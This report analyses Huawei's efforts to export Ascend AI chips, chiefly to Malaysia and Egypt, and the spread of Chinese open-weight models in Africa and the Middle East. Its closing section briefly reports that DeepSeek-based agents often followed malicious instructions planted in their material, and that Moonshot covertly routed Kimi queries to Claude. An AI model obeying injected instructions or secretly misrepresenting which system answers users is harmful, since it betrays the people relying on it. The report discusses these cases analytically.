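This happened in telecoms for good technical reasons. An operator has radio equipment on thousands of towers and cannot replace it all at once. Most early 5G networks also relied on the existing 4G network for control signals, which was simplest when one company had supplied both. The United States has had to provide nearly $5 billion to help its smaller operators remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, and few African governments could afford anything similar.

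Even in telecoms, the first supplier did not always keep the whole market. In 2006, ZTE won a Chinese-financed contract worth about $1.5 billion to build Ethiopia's national network. After complaints about quality, Ethiopia divided the next expansion between ZTE and Huawei in 2013, and later gave part of ZTE's share to Sweden's Ericsson. Chinese firms still kept most of the work.

AI chips should be easier to replace than a mobile network. They sit in one or two buildings, and their owner has to buy new ones every few years anyway. A customer running a common open-weight model could also rent computing power abroad while switching chips. Huawei's mobile equipment was as good as its competitors' and it could make as much as customers wanted, whereas its AI chips are well behind Nvidia's and in short supply. Buyers of those chips also face an American warning that the chips probably break US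 law, which telecoms operators buying from Huawei in 2005 did not.

Applications could tie a customer to Huawei for longer than chips could, especially a police system built around population records. Maintenance contracts and debts to Chinese banks would make switching suppliers even harder. A first sale could therefore give Huawei a lasting position in a particular ministry, but it is much less likely to give the company control of a country's whole AI market. Huawei has sold telecoms equipment in South Africa for more than two decades, yet Cassava's customers there rent Nvidia chips.

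### The African Union, Uganda and Zambia

The most serious allegations about Chinese technology in Africa concern access to data. China paid about $200 million for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied some of the computing equipment. In 2018 Le Monde, citing unnamed sources, reported that internal files were going to Shanghai every night. The sources said technicians had noticed data traffic peaking between midnight and 2 am, when the offices were almost empty. The African Union then bought its own servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them.

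China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and its commission's head, Moussa Faki Mahamat, called the allegations false. Huawei denied any part in a leak. Nobody has published the traffic records or identified the files, so the public cannot check whether the transfers took place, who received the data or whether Huawei's equipment was involved. Faki's denial is not conclusive, because he had diplomatic reasons to avoid a dispute with Beijing. In 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei, which suggests that its leaders either did not believe the report or accepted the risk.

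The allegations about Uganda and Zambia are better documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Ugandan security officials had tried and failed to use Israeli-made spyware to get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. They asked Huawei engineers working with them for help, and the engineers gained access within days. Police used what they found to stop a planned rally and arrest Wine and dozens of his supporters. In Zambia, according to the newspaper, Huawei employees helped the authorities get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who had criticised the president, and then locate them.

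Huawei rejected the report, and both governments denied wrongdoing. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party had told the newspaper that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to track down people who spread "fake news". The investigation did not show that Huawei's leaders in China knew about the help, that Beijing received any data, or that anything particular to Huawei's technology had made the spying possible.

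That last limit matters for the choice between American and Chinese suppliers, because buying Nvidia chips would not by itself stop a government from spying on its opponents. The problem in both countries was the engineers' willingness to help, and the Ugandan officials had first tried a product from a close American ally.

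## Where else has Huawei tried to sell Ascend chips, and why does Malaysia matter?

Huawei has been offering Ascend chips to foreign buyers since at least 2025, without a publicly known sale. Malaysia has come closest to buying them. Its government announced an AI system built on Huawei chips in May 2025 and withdrew the announcement a day later. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei again, this time for a project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). By 6 December, the government had not announced a supplier.

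Malaysia has much more to lose than Egypt by defying Washington, because its large data centre industry depends on American chips. Its choice may therefore be better evidence of whether American pressure works.

### The offers of 2025

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on Huawei's sales drive after interviewing about six people who knew of it. According to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*, which carried the story, Huawei had approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand and offered them Ascend 910B chips, numbering in the low thousands.

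Huawei was not ready to export its better chip, the 910C, because supply was too short, according to Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* (2025). It gave priority to Chinese firms that could not buy the best American chips. Nvidia told Reuters that export controls had in effect shut it out of China's data centre market, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, so Huawei had plenty of customers at home.

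These offers were about as large as the later Egyptian bid. Three thousand 910Bs can do roughly as much arithmetic as 1,200 H100s, and the 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid can do as much as about 1,000 H100s. Unlike in these earlier offers, Huawei offered a foreign government its newest chip in 2026.

In 2025 Huawei offered foreign customers the 910C only through remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that links 384 of the chips and has about the same peak speed as 300 H100s. This could suit a company that wanted to try its software on Ascend chips before buying any, but it would be a poor choice for a government seeking sovereign AI, because the government's data would go to China and come under Chinese law.

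Huawei has since looked to other markets. The Next Web reports that it promoted the 950DT at an event in South Korea in 2025. The head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business told the South China Morning Post that it was studying whether to sell the chips in Latin America.

| Market | Offer or plan | Source | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Low thousands of 910Bs | The Exchange Asia | An AI university in Abu Dhabi was not interested; no known sale |
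| Saudi Arabia | Low thousands of 910Bs | The Exchange Asia | Talks with a government agency; no known sale |
| Thailand | Low thousands of 910Bs | The Exchange Asia | Status of talks unclear; no known sale |
| Foreign customers generally | Remote use of CloudMatrix 384 | Firstpost | No known customer |
| Malaysia | About 3,000 Ascend chips | The Exchange Asia | The government backed away; Huawei said it had shipped none |
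| South Korea | Promotion of the 950DT | The Next Web | No known sale |
| Latin America | A study of whether to sell the 950DT | The Next Web | No known sale |

The Saudi talks seem to have gone furthest of those in the Gulf, and one of Bloomberg's sources called them "advanced". They involved the Saudi Data and AI Authority, whose spokesperson said only that the matter was outside its current scope. The kingdom had worked with Huawei on AI for years, but a state-backed AI investment fund had said it would give up Chinese technology if Washington asked. Four months later, Washington approved Humain's Nvidia purchases, which removed most of the kingdom's reason to want a few thousand 910Bs.

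South Korea looks like a difficult market for similar reasons. It is in Country Group A:5, so its companies can generally import Nvidia chips without the licence that Egypt needs. Parts of Latin America may be more promising. The Next Web reports that Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American, but does not say whether the Chinese machine will use Ascend chips.

### Malaysia's announcement and retreat

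In May 2025, about a week after Washington warned the world against using Ascend chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that her country would be the first to run Huawei's "Ascend GPU-powered AI servers at national scale". Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek would make one of its models available, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*.

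Teo did not say which Ascend model she meant, or whether "units" meant chips or servers. A typical server holds eight AI chips, so 3,000 servers would have contained 24,000. Bloomberg's later reporting refers to about 3,000 chips, which is closer to Huawei's other offers that year.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". He added that the administration was abandoning Biden's global chip caps "just in time". Teo's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason.

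Malaysia's investment ministry said the country would comply fully with "all applicable export control laws" and reaffirmed its "sovereign right" to make its own policies. The government presented the project as a private venture, and Huawei said it had sent no Ascend chips to Malaysia.

The Next Web attributes the retreat to the White House's concerns. The timing supports this, but what American officials told Malaysia in private is unknown. It is also possible that Teo announced a project the rest of the government had never approved.

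Malaysia had good reasons to avoid a quarrel that month, because the new chip controls being drafted in Washington mattered far more to it than three thousand Huawei chips. The American software company Oracle was planning a very large group of data centres there. Biden's rule would have barred the large American cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their worldwide capacity in a country like Malaysia, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Oracle to exceed that limit. The Trump administration was dropping the rule but had begun drafting new controls for countries it suspected of letting American chips through to China, including Malaysia.

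### The 2 billion ringgit project

Sixteen months later, on 7 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia's government was "seriously evaluating" Huawei's hardware as the backbone of a bigger project, a programme to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecoms company, manages the project. It is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

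Malaysia was considering the 910C, which Huawei had been unwilling to export a year earlier. The newer 950 line was still in limited production, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The 910C has been in use longer, including at Huawei's own site in Inner Mongolia. But the American guidance of May 2025 names the 910C, so Malaysia could hardly claim to have misunderstood the warning.

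Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, found that the number of chips was still unclear and that the government had not announced a supplier. The MYR2 billion budget allows a rough estimate. If a 910C costs $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, and a quarter of the budget goes to chips, Malaysia could buy about 6,000. The rest would pay for buildings, networks, software and staff. The chips would have the computing power of 4,700 H100s, more than four times what Huawei offered Egypt, and make up about 1.4% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

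Malaysia's reasons are known only in outline. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said the country does not want merely to consume foreign technology, and his government encourages local telecoms companies to build AI systems with foreign partners. One person familiar with the discussions said the government would treat the choice as purely commercial, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's story. Anwar's office, the digital ministry and Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg.

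The description "purely commercial" suits a government that wants to avoid offending either the United States or China, but it is not very convincing for a system that will hold state data and might break American law. The leak could also have helped Malaysia bargain by giving American companies and officials a reason to offer better terms, though there is no evidence that this is why the sources spoke.

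### What has Malaysia decided since September?

Malaysia is not publicly known to have chosen Huawei, rejected it or ordered any chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have responded publicly to this project. From mid-November, a different dispute with the United States, over American chips, took up most of the Malaysian government's attention.

The US rule that extended licensing to Malaysia on 19 November covers transfers within the country as well as imports, according to Morrison Foerster. A Malaysian operator would therefore generally need US permission to sell its Nvidia servers to another Malaysian company.

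A draft of the rule that extended licensing to Malaysia and Thailand already existed in July 2025, fourteen months before Bloomberg's report, so the timing does not fit the idea that the rule was punishment for considering Huawei. The official reason for the final version was the risk that chips would end up in China. The Huawei project may have made American officials less willing to exempt Malaysia, but this is speculation.

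Malaysia promised to comply and asked Washington to explain the requirements. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had that explanation, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day his deputy said Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

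Johari said officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He asked Washington for the customers' names.

Anwar cooperated, but with some defiance. On 24 November The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) reported him saying that Malaysia leaned towards neither power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. A week later he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips there send them only to the United States. He would not accept limits on Chinese or other foreign companies that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. He had put this position to Trump in Manila, and to the US secretary of state and trade representative,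 according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

That statement concerns factories in Malaysia, not what the government may buy for its own data centres, though the prime minister's open defence of Chinese investment at least leaves him room to choose Huawei. On 6 December he said Malaysia was "still negotiating" and that he had asked two ministers to find out how the restrictions would affect chipmakers and their workers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He hoped Southeast Asian countries would take a common position. The article does not mention Huawei.

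### What could Malaysia lose?

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The sovereign AI project is worth about 0.5% of that. Even a very low price from Huawei could not make up for a serious loss of access to American chips.

The loss would fall harder on Malaysian operators than on Oracle and Google, which could keep importing chips for their own use under the November rule's exemption for American companies. YTL, one of the best known Malaysian operators, also had to deny a press report in November that its data centre business had helped Chinese customers get access to Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*). Washington could show its displeasure over Huawei by delaying licences for companies like YTL.

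Telekom Malaysia would face a more direct risk than an Egyptian security agency. A telecoms company of its size almost certainly uses American software and equipment and makes payments in dollars, so a fine or the loss of American supplies would hurt it much more. BIS has not publicly punished anyone for using an Ascend chip, but a large company with lenders and customers to reassure may not want to risk being the first.

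Part of the data centre industry is already in trouble, regardless of what Malaysia decides about Huawei. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the November rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres, especially in Malaysia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Chinese companies rent much of this computing power, and the rule limits how much they can rent.

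Malaysia has tried to protect its access by policing the chip trade. In an October 2025 letter to the US commerce secretary, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called the country a high-risk route for smuggled chips but credited its officials with tightening their controls. He wanted Washington to help them identify the real owners of new data centre companies, and to test chip software that makes diversion harder. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized a $13 million shipment of chips bound for re-export. Shortly before the new American rule appeared, Malaysia was also considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

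Malaysia could lose the benefit of this record if it bought Huawei's chips, though the two issues are legally separate. Washington objects to smuggling because American chips may reach China, whereas a Huawei purchase would only bring Chinese chips into Malaysia.

Malaysia also has a reasonable argument for buying from Huawei. Telekom Malaysia would now need an American licence for a large Nvidia order. It could buy Ascends without asking Washington, but might be penalised later. A government that has just seen how quickly the rules can change may well want some computing power that the United States cannot withhold. The November rule gave Malaysia another reason to want Huawei's chips but also made buying them riskier. Outsiders cannot be confident which effect is stronger, because that depends on what Washington has threatened or offered in private.

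### How does Malaysia compare with Egypt?

| | Malaysia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 910C | 950 series, with 910Bs possible for 600 of the 2,008 |
| How the plan became known | A public programme; unnamed sources described the supplier talks | Documents and unnamed sources described a bid in a government tender |
| Exposure to US pressure | High, through a large industry that uses American chips | Lower in AI; greater in military relations |
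| Stage by early December 2026 | Evaluation, with no supplier announced | Bid submitted, with no award announced |

Egypt's process is formally further along, because Huawei has made a detailed offer there, with a timetable. Malaysia has a published budget and a company in charge, but there is no public sign of a formal Huawei bid.

The choice of chip also matters legally, because Washington has stronger evidence that making the 910C broke American rules than it does for the 950. This is because the 910C contains silicon from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

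Malaysia would find it harder than Egypt to keep a purchase secret. Anwar answers questions in parliament, the press follows the data centre industry closely, and the project is a public programme with a stated cost. Egypt could more plausibly hide a contract for partly military data centres. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would have to defend the choice in public, and other governments would see whether Washington punished it.

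Egypt can probably resist American pressure over chips more easily than Malaysia can. It has no large AI industry for the United States to damage, and Washington values its military cooperation. Malaysia has some leverage, since American companies make chips there and would suffer in a trade dispute, but its retreat in 2025 suggests that its data centre industry makes it cautious. A Malaysian purchase would therefore be stronger evidence than an Egyptian one that the American warning had failed.

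### Has Huawei ever exported an Ascend chip?

The Next Web wrote in August that a completed Egyptian sale would be the first confirmed Ascend export. The cases above are consistent with this, since the Gulf and Thai offers produced no known orders, Huawei denied shipping chips to Malaysia, and CloudMatrix 384 stayed in China. Bloomberg's September report is also consistent, since it said Malaysia's government would be the first foreign one known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

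The claim covers only confirmed exports. In 2025 Bloomberg described the chips as "largely" confined to China, so a few may be elsewhere. Huawei runs cloud regions in several countries and could install Ascend servers in one of them without selling them. A private company could also buy a small number, directly or from a reseller, and would have good reason not to disclose the purchase after the American warning. There is no good public evidence that either has happened on a significant scale.

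A large sale would be harder to hide than a small one, and Huawei would want other customers to hear about it. Huawei therefore probably had no major foreign Ascend customer before the Egyptian tender, though some Ascend chips may have left China.

Limited supply could further delay Huawei's first big export. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money they had set aside for Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). One cause is the new US limit on renting Nvidia chips abroad. By increasing demand for Chinese chips, the limit may have left Huawei with fewer to offer Malaysia, although Huawei could still fill a small order.

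## Is Chinese AI spreading by routes other than chips?

Yes, Chinese AI models are spreading much faster than Chinese chips. Huawei has no publicly known foreign sale of its Ascend chips, while thousands of African developers have turned to Chinese AI models in the past year, according to The New York Times' *China's AI is surging across Africa*. Egypt's national language model, Karnak, is an extended version of a Chinese one.

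Washington has far weaker tools against Chinese AI models than against chips. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and no publicly known US rule bars a foreign government from running a Chinese one.

### The Chinese model inside Karnak

Egypt's communications ministry launched Karnak, a national AI language model, in February 2026. *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), a release from the government's IT industry agency, ITIDA, says the model powers a tutor for high-school pupils and an assistant that explains regulations to citizens and small businesses. The release does not mention China. When the ministry launched a pilot chatbot in August, it said its engineers had improved "the latest global open-source models", according to Telecompaper's *Egyptian government launches pilot version of Karnak Chat*. MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches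 Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM* reports that the ministry also said Karnak could strengthen Egypt's digital sovereignty.

*Karnak*, a technical description published by the ministry's Applied Innovation Center, names the model's starting point as Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Egyptian engineers added layers, increasing it from 30 billion to about 40 billion parameters. They also changed how it splits text into tokens, so that Arabic words break into fewer pieces, and then trained it further. This took real work, but Alibaba paid for the original training run. Another of the centre's models, *AIC-1*, uses an older version of Qwen.

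Karnak needs very little hardware, since at 8 bits per parameter it takes up about 40 gigabytes, half the memory of a single Nvidia H100. In April 2026 the communications minister and Microsoft discussed connecting it to Microsoft's cloud platforms in Egypt, according to the Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt committed to accelerating emerging technologies* (2026). Neither has announced an agreement. If they reached one, an American company would host a national model derived from Alibaba's.

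### Using Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips

Any government with suitable computers could do what Egypt did. Its engineers would download the model's parameters, load them onto Nvidia chips using standard software such as PyTorch, and run the model without contacting the developer again. Four Nvidia B300s have enough memory for a Chinese model with 700 billion parameters. At Epoch AI's assumed price, they would cost about $160,000, excluding servers and networking.

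Even G42, the Abu Dhabi company that gave up Huawei's equipment to get American chips, has used a Chinese model. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen, and ran it on chips from the American firm Cerebras. The conditions Washington negotiated for hardware evidently did not keep Chinese models out.

A government can also rent computing from a Chinese company. Huawei, for example, offers it through a cloud region in Cairo. Alibaba's cloud business operates in South Africa, according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council.

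Renting computing from Chinese clouds is a weaker way around the controls than downloading a model. Huawei's chip shortage also affects its cloud business, and customers who knowingly rent Ascend chips could face some legal risk because of the US warning against them. No public figures show how much AI computing African or Middle Eastern customers rent from Chinese clouds.

### How widely do people use Chinese models?

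The most quoted figures come from CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*. Only Microsoft's figures are specific to Africa or the Middle East.

| Measure | Finding | What it captures | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
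| Share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for about 400 models | Chinese models rose from under 15% to over 54% in the year to September 2026 | Developers who compare models and switch easily | Direct subscriptions, models on private machines, users' locations | CNN |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open models were Chinese in August 2026 | Interest in open models | Closed models, and whether anyone used the files | Xinhua |
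| Use of DeepSeek | Two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions in late 2025 | People using one Chinese service | Qwen and other Chinese models, and products made with them | Microsoft |

CNN describes the OpenRouter figure as "global usage", which is too broad because many of the largest customers buy directly from the developer rather than through OpenRouter. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate AI sales to American businesses, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). In July, only 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in its data paid for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

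Download counts are even harder to interpret. The Applied Innovation Center page on Hugging Face showed about 4,500 monthly downloads of Karnak in May 2026. An undated copy of the site's figures, DEV.co's *Karnak-40B-v1.0*, gives 185,900 downloads over 30 days. One period is unlikely to have had forty times as many users as the other. An automated system can produce thousands of downloads by fetching the file each time it starts, and a ministry could serve a million citizens from a single download.

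Microsoft's estimate is the most relevant, but it is rough. It is based on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences between countries, and the company competes with DeepSeek. eMarketer's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* puts DeepSeek's market share at 11% to 14% in parts of Africa, including Ethiopia and Uganda. Microsoft estimates that 6.8% of working-age people in those two countries use any generative AI. If DeepSeek's share is a share of users, fewer than 1% of working-age people there were using it. Microsoft gives the same figure of 6.8% for six neighbouring countries, so it seems to have made a single estimate for the region.

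There is less evidence for the Middle East. Microsoft found strong uptake of DeepSeek in Iran and very little in Israel, where people already had good alternatives. For the Arab countries, the best evidence comes from individual projects such as Karnak, which show that Chinese models are in serious use but not how common they are.

### Why developers choose them

Price is the reason developers give most often. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese model for JibuDocs, a tool for searching paper records. He spent roughly $25,000 and estimated that Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

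That works out at 2.5 cents a file for the open Chinese model and a dollar for the closed commercial service. A dollar is a lot for a model to read one document once, so Simons was presumably counting repeated use. American companies publish open-weight models too, and one of those might have saved him nearly as much, so the comparison better supports choosing an open model than choosing a Chinese one.

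Uganda is a fairer test. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher, and his team chose Qwen for Sunflower, a system that gives farmers weather and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. They also tried tools from Meta and Google, but Qwen understood the languages better, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting models, which have 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and reports the best comprehension yet achieved in most Ugandan languages. The team seems to have chosen Qwen for its quality as well as its cost.

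Scarce hardware is another reason to choose Chinese models. Michael Michie, whose company EverseTech builds AI systems in Kenya, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose a Chinese model, partly because it needs less computing power. Other companies use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance-technology firm, uses models from China's Zhipu AI for high-volume work such as extracting data.

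As a Chinese state news agency, Xinhua has an incentive to choose success stories. But The New York Times also reported on Mwebaze's work, and the published research confirms which model he used.

### What has Washington done about Chinese models?

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The agencies say the technique can be legitimate, but that these companies used resellers and shared accounts to get around American firms' restrictions and extract billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing rejected the accusation.

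Some of the advisory's dates do not fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may have only the period wrong.

The advisory has little advice for users abroad. Its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies, which should detect suspicious accounts, quietly make their answers less useful to copiers, and share information. These steps might slow the next generation of Chinese models, but they cannot affect a model that a customer has already downloaded. The base model of Egypt's Karnak, for example, dates from July 2025, before the campaign that the agencies attribute specifically to Alibaba.

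Washington has also put diplomatic pressure on other governments. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race With China* (2026) described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft concerned Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI. The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) quoted a line from the draft, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026) reported that countries that joined China's AI framework would be excluded from the American coalition.

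It is unclear whether the department sent the letter in that form. Kazakhstan had already joined both groups, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), so it was an early test of the threat. Egypt praised China's new AI organisation during Xi's visit and would face the same choice if it wanted to join both.

The letter concerns membership of diplomatic groups, so a government could sign with Washington while its companies kept downloading Qwen. The United States would have trouble objecting, because American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, according to CNN.

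| | Huawei's chips | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Main US action | A warning that making, selling or using them probably breaks US law | An advisory to American AI companies, and pressure on governments to pick a side |
| Legal threat to a foreign user | Fines, prison or loss of American exports | None publicly known |
| Limit on supply | Factories and memory, which export controls restrict | Almost none, since copying a file is nearly free |
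| Can the supplier cut off a customer? | It can withhold parts, repairs and new chips | It can withhold new versions, but not files already downloaded |

Washington's best way to influence which models are used is probably through the American chips they run on. It could refuse to license Nvidia chips to a data centre unless the operator agreed not to run Chinese models. This condition would be hard to enforce, because a model on a private server looks much like any other large file. The published terms of the Qatar agreement do not cover the choice of model.

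### China's offer to developing countries

In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. CNN reports that 29 countries have joined, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, while Pax Silica includes more than two dozen countries and the European Union. In September Xi told leaders of developing countries meeting in India that they should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to CNN's *Trump won’t put the brakes on AI* (2026). He also proposed a global agreement on governing AI but gave no details.

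China also offers practical help with weather forecasting. In July its weather agency gave Djibouti an improved early-warning system called MAZU, which produces three-day forecasts for squares 3 kilometres across instead of 9. The agency plans to extend the system to 30 countries within five years. A poor country may benefit more from this modest kind of AI than from access to the world's best chatbot.

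Eric Olander, who edits the China-Global South Project, a research organisation, told CNN that developers in poorer countries may prefer a cheap Chinese model to a slightly better one that requires an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud. He doubts that DeepSeek or Moonshot will earn much from this. Huawei and other companies that supply the equipment and services around the models may do better. That would give Huawei a good reason to want its chips in Egypt, though Karnak shows that a customer can use a Chinese model without buying the equipment and services around it.

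US chip controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI, but they probably contributed to its appeal and may have helped it spread. CNN attributes the Chinese industry's turn to open models partly to the controls, which left developers short of computing power and looking for another way to compete.

Beijing may not remain so generous. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open models and might not continue. ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to Chinese models, which would be at odds with Xi's speeches.

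African officials mostly want to avoid choosing between the United States and China. John Tanui, the Kenyan technology official who negotiated with Microsoft, said African countries hope to use the strengths of both powers, according to China's Science and Technology Daily.

### Security, censorship and dependence

The risk to data depends mainly on where a model runs. Questions typed into DeepSeek's chatbot go to the company's servers in China, but a ministry can run a copy of the model on its own machines without sending anything to DeepSeek. Users of a hosted service may not know which company's model is answering them. Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had secretly passed some questions meant for its Kimi model to Claude, including some from a user believed to have links with the Chinese military.

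Running a model locally does not remove its flaws. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. That model is now old, and the testers work for a rival government. Even so, a ministry should run its own tests before giving any such system access to public records.

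Censorship can come from a model's later training as well as from its original developer. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that Sunflower gave flattering answers about Uganda's own government. Its answer to why members of parliament earn so much was that they work hard and that high pay attracts talent. Alibaba's original Qwen models freely described the salaries as controversial. The extra training that turned Qwen into Sunflower therefore seems the likelier cause, whether or not anyone intended the result. A government that wanted a compliant model could presumably train an American one in the same way.

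Some researchers see Chinese models as a route to independence. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that Kenyan researchers want African governments to build their own systems on them. A country that did this would have more control than if it rented a finished service, and could keep using its system after a political dispute. But it would still rely on foreign chips, and on foreign developers for the next big improvement. Egypt could replace Qwen with another base model, although its engineers would have to repeat much of their training and testing.

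Closed American services also carry risks for customers, because the provider can raise prices, withdraw a model or refuse to serve a country, and can often see what users ask. If American companies follow the advisory on distillation, they will subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of copying their models. The agencies list resellers among the suspicious routes, so a Kenyan firm that sent Claude a million documents through a reseller might be mistaken for a copier, get worse answers and never find out why.
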